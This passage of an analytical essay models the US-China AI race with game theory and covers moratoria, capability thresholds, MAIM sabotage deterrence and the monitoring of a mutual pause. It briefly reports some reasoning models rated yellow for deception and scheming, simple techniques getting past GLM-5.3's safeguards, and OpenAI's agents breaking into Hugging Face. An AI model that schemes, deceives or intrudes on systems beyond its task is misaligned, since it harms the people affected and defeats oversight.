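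Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result at the think tank RAND. Their two countries choose between a careful and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *A* is the payoff for getting there first and *B* the payoff for getting there second. A careful country facing an accelerated one has a chance *x*, less than half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c* from misuse, loss of control or conflict. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

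$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival is careful. Suppose accelerating raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and coming first instead of second is worth 10 units. The expected gain is then 2 units. If the shared cost is above 2, each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a coordination game with the same two equilibria as a stag hunt.

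In a version with repeated rounds, the countries also benefit from AI before AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating offers a net gain of 1 unit when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development must yield only about 0.11 units more per round before then to offset this gain. If the chance is 50%, it must yield a full unit more. Ordinary commercial benefits therefore become a weaker reason for patience as AGI gets closer. They may not be a reason for patience even earlier, since a company that accelerates can usually sell better products sooner.

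In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues make the most detailed case that a ban on building superintelligence could serve each state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. The winner's system is safe if that state paused, but if it raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and everyone suffers. The 15% comes from their reading of expert surveys. The median estimate for human extinction in these surveys is often around 5%, but many researchers give higher odds for catastrophe defined more broadly.

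A state is more likely to win if it races while its rival pauses. If the two are equally capable and luck plays only a small part, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, or more if the loser shares some of the benefits. A catastrophe is worth −*K*, where *K* can be greater than 1.

If *K* is 3, for example, the four payoffs are roughly 0.50 for C, 0.33 for T, −0.03 for R and −0.19 for S. These payoffs make a stag hunt, in which a state would hold back if its rival did, but not alone. The same formulas give the thresholds below for a winner-takes-all race in which luck plays a small part.

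| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same | Only a race is stable | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *K* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause | *K* above 8.9 |
| 73% | *K* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: both race or both pause | *K* above 4.3 |
| 88% | *K* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: leader pauses, follower races | *K* above 3.6 |

The paper calls the outcome "Preemption" when only a race is stable and "Safe Harmony" when only a joint pause is stable. "Trust" covers the range where either can hold. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower doesn't. With an 88% chance of winning, the leader is confident enough to pause. But the follower can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing, and may think that worth the risk. A careful leader should worry about this case in particular, because its own restraint gives the follower that opportunity.

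These thresholds are not very high for a disaster that might end civilisation. If both governments thought losing control was ten times as bad as winning was good, both would pause in every row. In the unequal rows, the follower would still race if the leader raced, but the leader does better by pausing whatever the follower does. A smaller gap in value between winning and losing safely also lowers the thresholds. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If luck plays a larger part, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2. In the paper's formulas one of the two states always wins, so luck is uncertainty about who will win, although the paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

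A pause in this model is weaker than a moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence safely and takes the prize. The model therefore compares a careful race with a careless one. An open-ended ban would give neither state the prize, so a government that badly wanted it might be less willing to wait.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite researchers' open letters of 2023, polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence shows that researchers and the public have become more worried, but the relevant estimate of *K* is the one held by the people in office, and their record since then is less encouraging. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and dismissed the calls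 for a slowdown in September 2026.

A single, final choice is also unrealistic, because rivals can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this continuously. AI development has a top speed of 1, and safety improves at a fixed speed *g*. Once the best model gets ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

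The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing its actual value. Two strategies are compared, constant racing and permanent pacing (keeping development level with safety). Of the two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, only pacing is when it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, and both are in between. Here *g* is the speed of safety as a fraction of the top speed. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety moving at half the top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety moves at 90% of the top speed, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm then gives up little by pacing.

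In one example from the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once. Slowing down would be better for the leader than racing at once if the rival were willing to pace as well after catching up. At a hazard below 0.5, both firms get a higher payoff from racing than from pacing together.

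Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Governments that also care about their citizens' lives should be easier to persuade to show restraint, if they believe the risk is real.

### Assumptions that could change the game

In all these models, a state has reason to race only if the prize is worth the danger. In Gan's example, lowering the prize, *Z*, from 4 to 1.5 makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does, even with the risks from the top row. As *Z* grows without limit, the highest risk a state would accept to advance alone rises from 34% towards 55%. It goes no higher because joint restraint already gives the state half of the control, and advancing can at most double that.

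It is unclear whether the winner would get such a prize. Abraham and colleagues note that a follower may benefit from the leader's efforts, and that a large enough advantage for the follower would change the game. The short lag between American and Chinese models also suggests that the loser of one stage may soon have much of what the winner had. However, this evidence comes from a period when neither country could use AI to take over the other's research or disable its weapons. A state that could do so might need only a few months' lead.

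Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare the AI competition between the two countries to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at the beginning should probably run, but two runners who both start at the beginning should agree to cancel the race. They argue that a closer AI race should likewise make both countries more interested in a truce, because each has a larger chance of losing everything.

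They also consider races with momentum, where each step ahead is worth more than the last, for example because AI speeds up economic growth. A country that is already far ahead then has good reason to keep racing. But equal rivals gain little from their first steps, since each can match the other's investment.

Goldstein and Salib compare a race (R) with a truce (C). To know whether the truce will hold, a government also has to compare C with T, the result of racing while the other state stops. Two equal states may both prefer a truce to a race, yet each would win easily if only the other stopped. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the cost at which joint restraint becomes possible is lowest when the states are equal, which supports the case for a truce between close rivals. But the cost at which a joint pause becomes the only stable outcome is also highest when they are equal.

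A government that expects to win a race may not want an agreement. Suppose it expects 90% of the control from a race but only half from an agreement, and puts the risk from a race at 20%. With Gan's other numbers, the race is worth 2.88 to it and the agreement 2.5. When both sides prefer the race, game theorists call the situation deadlock. Better information about risk, or evidence that its lead is smaller than it thinks, could change such a government's mind.

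The rivals also need to agree roughly about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks. Suppose one government believes the top row of Gan's table applies and the other believes the stag-hunt row does. The first advances whatever the other does. The second would hold back if the first did, but it sees that the first won't, so it advances too. If the second government believes the bottom row applies, it holds back anyway and lets the first take control. For both to hold back, both must be worried about AI, and each must have good reason to think the other is. Both governments also may not know where the danger begins.

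Risk aversion can favor either restraint or racing. Goldstein and Salib think a cautious state should avoid a race that it might lose. Dasdan suspects that caution makes the race worse, because leaders may see falling behind as certain and immediate, and an accident as only possible and far off. They disagree about which loss leaders fear more, and leaders in Washington and Beijing may fear different ones.

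Two players are a fair simplification while the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else, but each further contender makes trust harder. In the stag hunt above, a state had to be 92% sure of joint restraint to hold back. A state with one rival holds back if it is 95% sure that the rival will too. If it has two independent rivals and is 95% sure of each, it is only 90% sure that both will hold back, so it advances. Roussel and colleagues also expect a moratorium to be rational less often with more players.

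Finally, neither state decides as a single person. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, but a company and its government may disagree about whether to race. American laboratory heads, for example, wanted a slowdown that Trump rejected. Roussel and colleagues add that an American government faces a presidential election every four years and may choose a policy that helps it politically even if that policy harms the country later. Individual leaders can also have personal stakes. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a long delay as a death sentence.

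## How dangerous capability thresholds change the rivals' choices

Even if two rival states would both hold back near a catastrophe, they have to know when they are near one. Developers and governments try to find out by setting capability thresholds (levels of ability above which a model needs special limits) and testing models against them.

### How each country sets and tests thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many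 hardened systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A competitor's actions can therefore change a company's threshold, even if the company's own model is as dangerous as before.

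In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a Chinese equivalent, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits that nobody should cross. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone they need stronger safeguards and tighter control over deployment, and in the red zone they should suspend development, deployment or both. Assessors assign a model to a zone by considering where it will run, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

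The laboratory tested 18 models against these lines the same month. None crossed a red line.

| Danger | Where the models fell |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack, uncontrolled AI research | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication, deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical harm | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |

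Test scores alone may not establish whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. In the biological case, the laboratory had scores for these models but needed a more detailed account of how an attacker would use them before it could say whether they had crossed the threshold. The cyberattack result was out of date within about a year.

Official rules are looser than these frameworks. An American executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary testing of high-risk models before deployment, as Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper explain in The Wire China. They add that the Cyberspace Administration of China has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and that a think tank close to the Chinese government tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Neither government's measure sets a capability level at which a developer must stop training.

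Some researchers would draw the line much earlier. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help to build a model that can, or could be modified to do either. This definition could cover a system that is good at AI research but has never helped anyone carry out an attack. Barnett favors an early threshold because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, so a government that waits until the model exists has far more hardware to monitor.

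### What Anthropic gained by holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release, giving access to trusted defenders of important software through Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's skill at writing exploits, code that turns a software flaw into an attack, as one of the main reasons. Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, turn them into building blocks and combine these into a complete attack.

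Outside tests supported Anthropic's account. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend.

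Nobody could tell from the usual lag how long this lead would last. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Zhipu model about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. AISI found a similar lag, but warned that it didn't predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's recent jump.

Zhipu announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did less well at building attacks. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Zhipu's own figures comparing the model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

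| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, on exploiting real flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

With four more hours, Mythos 5 completed another 66 tasks and GLM-5.3 another 25, so the gap may be wider on difficult problems.

Zhipu held back the weights for about two weeks to assess the model's security and strengthen its safeguards. It also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. But developers can't easily restrict a function to certain users once anyone can copy and alter the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models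 with their safeguards on.

Fasano and colleagues, who published their analysis for Anthropic on September 29, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. The chairmen of the two House committees later described the two models' levels as comparable. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in warning about its model, but others also found the model unusually capable. CAISI had already named it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. These results show that it gained the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview in about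 five months, but not that it was equally good.

Defenders used those months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. How much this improved security depends on how fast people install the fixes. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, they will fix 69% during a five-month delay before the rival model arrives, but only 25% if halving the number takes a year. A government that expects a rival to catch up soon may therefore do more good by speeding up repairs than by slightly lengthening the delay.

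A short delay is less useful than a long one, but it also costs the developer less, because the developer can release its own model and stop losing sales once a rival has published an equally dangerous one. The developer still loses the customers who left in the meantime and has to do the work of setting up restricted access. Expecting a rival to catch up in five months is therefore a poor reason to release immediately, provided that defenders can do something useful in that time.

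The delay ends when the first developer publishes its model. If five developers can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back for a year, the chance that all five do so is 59%. With 20 developers, it is 12%. Beijing is therefore better placed to maintain a delay than any single Chinese company, because it could bind all of them with one release rule. Washington also gains more from its own restraint if such a rule exists.

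The case doesn't show whether keeping Mythos Preview private slowed Zhipu down. Secrecy can delay a follower that learns by distilling the leader's outputs. But Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale well before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, and Baptista and Chen describe Fable 5 as the same model as Mythos 5 with cybersecurity safeguards. Zhipu may have learned something from Fable 5, or reached the same ability through its own training.

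### Secrets that others can also discover

Keeping a model private doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery with a different one. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

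The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses. But if two American companies could make such discoveries at about the same time, a Chinese laboratory might soon make them too, and it would have no obligation to tell anyone.

Secrets in cryptography have lasted for very different lengths of time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now known as RSA. Three researchers at MIT published the same method four years later, while GCHQ kept its own work secret until 1997. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, in 1974, but kept quiet about it at the NSA's request. Outside researchers published it about 15 years later.

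Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a secret stockpile of ordinary software flaws in a year. The security researchers Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. Both estimates describe people searching largely by hand. The rate is probably higher when several laboratories set similar models to work on the same problems. If outsiders have a 5% chance each month of finding a particular weakness, it has a 74% chance of staying secret for six months but only a 29% chance of staying secret for two years. Two years is a short time in which to replace the cryptography in banks, satellites and old industrial equipment.

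The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. There is a reasonable case for such a request, because spies could steal any further result and each researcher who knows it could leak it. Rivals could also learn just from the announcement of a weakness that a search may succeed. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

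*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing the research. She favours careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stopped, a rival could find a weakness they didn't know about and use it against systems that Americans had seen no reason to replace.

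This argument is strongest where a repair exists. Cryptographers already have new standards that the companies say are unaffected by the weaknesses, so defenders can use a discovery to decide what to replace first. In biology, where Amodei fears that a defence could take years longer than an attack, finding a new danger before a rival does may mostly increase the number of people who could cause it. The choice between secrecy and research therefore depends on both how fast defenders can respond and how close the rival is.

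### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments with unknown thresholds

A feared catastrophe can make cooperation easier if everyone knows the exact threshold that triggers it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with 400 people in groups of ten. Each person had €11 to buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member. Each member also had €20 in a separate fund and lost €15 of it if the group bought too few chips to prevent a "catastrophe". Members could first propose a group target and pledge an amount, but pledges were not binding.

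The version with a known threshold resembles the stag hunt. The group needed 150 chips, and each member ended with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 and €16 if nobody bought any. Once the other nine had bought their share, a member who skipped one €1 chip would cause the catastrophe and lose €15.

In another version, the group knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. The group still did best by buying all 200, which left each member with €30. But a member who skipped one chip now raised the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Skipping it saved the member €1 and cost 20 cents on average (15 cents from the added risk and 5 cents that the chip would have paid), so the game was a prisoner's dilemma again.

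Groups usually prevented the catastrophe when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20 instead of exactly €15, reduced cooperation much less. People can apparently cooperate to avoid a disaster of unknown size as long as they know the threshold that triggers it.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. Members behaved very differently depending on whether the range of possible thresholds was wider or narrower than about 16 chips, the dividing line implied by the payoffs. If the threshold is between 145 and 155, a member who skips the last €1 chip saves €1 but loses €1.55 on average. If it is between 140 and 160, the average loss is only 80 cents. Research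 that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would therefore still leave each member with a reason to free-ride.

Two states should find this easier than ten students, because each bears more of the damage it causes. If two players shared the same total gains and losses, skipping a chip in the most uncertain version would cost each of them €1, the same as the chip itself, so they would have almost no temptation to free-ride. Governments can also watch each other over time and respond, whereas the participants made a single final decision.

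Other differences make the AI case harder. A state that advances alone may gain power over its rival, whereas no participant gained power over the rest by refusing to buy chips. The participants also knew the range and agreed on it, while two governments may have quite different ideas of where the danger begins.

Suppose a catastrophe would harm each of two states 60 times as much as a state gains from one more step of progress, and the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next 100 steps. The first step has a 1% chance of crossing it, so the expected harm to the state that takes it is 0.6 times the gain, and a state that considers only itself goes ahead. Each safe step makes the next one riskier, because the threshold must lie among the steps that remain, and the state stops after 40 steps. By then it has run a 40% chance of causing the catastrophe. If it also counted the harm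 to its rival, the expected harm from the first step would be 1.2 times the gain, and it would not start.

Overshooting may also be hard to undo. Barnett thinks governments may find it difficult or impossible to know when they have passed the point after which they can no longer restrain AI. Deleting a dangerous model may not reassure a rival, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and a state can't easily prove it has kept no copies.

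Rivals could respond by agreeing on a testable limit well below the suspected danger, such as one of the Shanghai framework's yellow lines. Loke and Casper suggest that technical working groups could eventually discuss shared red lines, and that the two countries should start with open-weight models because researchers anywhere can examine them. An agreed limit would remove the uncertainty about which step breaks the rules. However, it wouldn't recreate the incentives of the 150-chip game, where the catastrophe followed automatically. A state that passes a cautious political limit may suffer no harm unless its rival responds.

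### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect rival states to sabotage any project that comes close to giving one of them dominance through AI. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return.

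The argument assumes that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Critics doubt that AI would give a state such dominance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites work by Coates that finds it unlikely, because the winner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level, but adds that a government may act on its fear of a rival's dominance even if such dominance is impossible. A government may also react to a private company's progress. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power.

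A threatened state will attempt sabotage only if it also prefers sabotage to waiting. Suppose it values preventing the rival's success at 100 and a war at -200, and sabotage has a 50% chance of working. Sabotage is then better than waiting if the chance that it starts a war is below 25%. A hidden cyberattack might meet that condition, while a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country would not. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range, and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

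A state must also be able to sabotage a rival's project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues list options ranging from spying to cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, which supports their case. But Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continues, the targets will become smaller and less obvious. Attacking a data centre also does little against a finished model that has copies elsewhere.

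The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has raised a related objection, that a state watching buildings and electricity may miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't need perfect intelligence, since a developer may hold back if it thinks discovery is likely. That reply deals fairly well with missed projects but not with false alarms, which could start the conflict that deterrence should prevent. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July was unintended. A similar accident that hit a Chinese laboratory could look like sabotage, and such cases are one use for the incident channel that Washington announced in September.

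Finally, the threat of sabotage has to make both states hold back, rather than hide their projects or strike first. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, but MAIM requires it to stop a rival's project in time, without knowing how close the project is to succeeding. Sabotage is useless if it comes too late, so the state has a reason to attack early, and the rival has a reason to bury its data centres, disperse its chips and rush the last stage.

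Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce these dangers by making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of each other's projects. These measures would help, but some require a good deal of cooperation, and a developer that shows a rival where its computing is located also shows the rival what to attack. More broadly, they argue that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so governments should at least make the situation more stable. This is a good reason to discuss red lines and protect civilians, but it doesn't establish that the threat of sabotage will deter rivals.

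Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A rival's fear depends on how likely it thinks it is that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States will get that advantage, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival puts these at 50%, 80% and 60%, it sees a 24% danger. If it would attack above 20%, persuading it to lower the last figure to 45% would bring the danger down to 18%, below that threshold, even though the rival still wouldn't trust Washington very much.

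Promises alone may not achieve this. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage and then break its word, because the gain might far outweigh the damage to its reputation. A peaceful government could also change its mind or lose an election. Patell and Guest therefore consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to use AI later to threaten a rival's survival. They admit that credible restraint is hard to show if everyone is certain that the United States will gain such power alone. Some Americans would also see reassurance as a concession. Patell and Guest reply that its purpose is to spare the United States a very damaging war, and that Washington sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to maximize the chance of victory.

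## What keeps a mutual pause stable

Threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres risks a war. Two governments that agree to pause can make a milder threat, to start building again if the other cheats. The main danger to their agreement is a breakout, in which one country secretly advances while the other keeps to the pause. The other country then has to notice and restart within the response window, the time before the breakout becomes decisive. Gan uses a small game to work out how much monitoring this takes, whether both countries would pay for it and for how long.

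### Deterring a breakout

Gan starts from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 2.5 for a joint pause (C), 3.2 for advancing alone (T), 1.0 for a race (R) and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances (S).

Under the agreement, the leading country proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides in private whether to pause or advance. Monitoring turns up evidence of a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month, so the chance of a finding within *w* months is $1-e^{-mw}$. A country that learns of a breakout in time can restart, which returns both to the race with a payoff of 1.0 each. If it learns too late, the country that broke out keeps its payoff of 3.2.

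A country keeps to the pause if cheating pays no better on average:

$$e^{-mw}\,T + (1-e^{-mw})\,R \le C$$

Solving for *m* gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

$$m \ge \frac{\xi}{w}, \qquad \xi = \ln\frac{T-R}{C-R} = \ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} = 0.383$$

At the start of the pause, the window for discovering a cheat is 12 months, the time the follower needs to catch up. Deterring cheating then requires a discovery rate of 0.032 per month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. At that rate, a cheat has a 32% chance of being discovered within the window. This is enough to deter cheating because a successful breakout adds 0.7 to what a country gets from pausing, while discovery subtracts 1.5.

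This is a low standard, and a nervous government might not accept it. If the rival broke out anyway, perhaps because a new leader wanted the prize more, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

Both countries also have to think the monitoring is worth its price. If each pays *η* per unit, it will accept no more than its gain from pausing instead of racing can cover:

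$$m \le \frac{C-R}{\eta} = \frac{1.5}{27} = 0.056$$

At the start, the monitoring that deters a breakout reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than racing. Even if both countries spent the most on monitoring that they would both agree to, an attempted breakout would succeed about half the time, so the agreement gives little protection against a rival that can't be deterred.

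The two limits meet at a window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the burden of deterring a breakout outweighs the benefit of the pause, and the two countries race.

### Why the pause gets harder to keep

During the pause, laboratories stop training stronger models, but factories keep making chips, and in Gan's model computing power doubles every six months. The later a follower starts to cheat, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to match the leader's frozen models.

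| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the catch-up time is below 6.89 months, and a pause with enough monitoring has a lower payoff than the 1.0 from racing. The gap between the two countries' models is still the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the models would get no warning.

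A deadline for inspectors to detect a breakout can go out of date in the same way. Suppose the agreement gives them a year. A follower that breaks out in month 12 of the pause catches up after 8.6 months, so inspectors who find the breakout after ten months have met the deadline but are too late to help. The two countries would have to shorten the deadline as the pause went on, or plan an earlier restart.

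Gan estimates how much other changes would move the end date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

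With cheap monitoring, the example stops at month 31.8 only because Gan plans a 36-month pause. By then, a cheat could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

A pause is more stable if the follower also promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does, because each country gets the benefit only while both comply. In Gan's simulations, this matched research cuts the risk that remains after a 36-month pause by about a third. Cutting the game's 10% risk by that proportion raises the payoff from pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is long enough. Inspecting the safety work adds to the cost of monitoring, but the longer pause is still worth having unless that cost rises by more than 27%.

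### Equal rivals have less time

A lead gives the leading country time because a follower that cheats has to close the gap first. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it catches up, and its research speeds up as it gets more chips. If it has as much computing power as the leader and trails by six months, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the original price, but at half the price they could at least begin a pause.

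If the two countries' models are equally good, a country that cheats takes the lead on the first day. Monitoring can't prevent that, so a pause between equals is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a breakout takes six months of full-speed progress to become decisive, no agreement works at the original price. If it takes 12 months, the pause can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

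The United States and China are closer than the rivals in Gan's main example. By the earlier estimate, China might need only about seven months to catch up if the United States stopped. That is barely above the 6.89 months the agreement requires, so a pause on these terms would stop being worthwhile almost as soon as it began. Goldstein and Salib argued that a close race gives both countries more reason to want a truce. They may be right, but a close race also gives each less time to detect cheating.

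Unequal prospects also shorten a pause. If the leader can expect 55% of strategic control and the follower 45%, the follower gains less by pausing and is more tempted to break out, so the last month in which the pause can be sustained falls from 18.9 to 10.8.

### When nobody believes the threat to restart

Detecting cheating is useless if the other country does not respond. In Gan's example, restarting its own programme is worthwhile for that country. Restarting recovers half of the strategic control, and that half is worth 2. With a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the expected gain is 1.2. Subtracting 0.6 for running the programme and 0.2 for the added danger from a second programme leaves a net gain of 0.4.

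Now suppose a race carries a 60% risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier game of chicken, instead of 40%. The gain from restarting falls to 0.8 and the loss rises to 1.0. A government that discovers a breakout would now rather wait and hope that the cheat keeps control of its AI. The cheat can work this out beforehand, so more inspectors won't deter it.

In Gan's simulations, an immediate race carries an 80% risk, so high that the leader's threat to restart isn't credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring price, the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. Lower risk doesn't necessarily make the agreement last longer. If developing AI at full speed carried a 25% risk for a single country instead of 75%, the threat would be credible from the first day, but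 avoiding a race would be worth so little that neither country would pay for monitoring after month 0.1.

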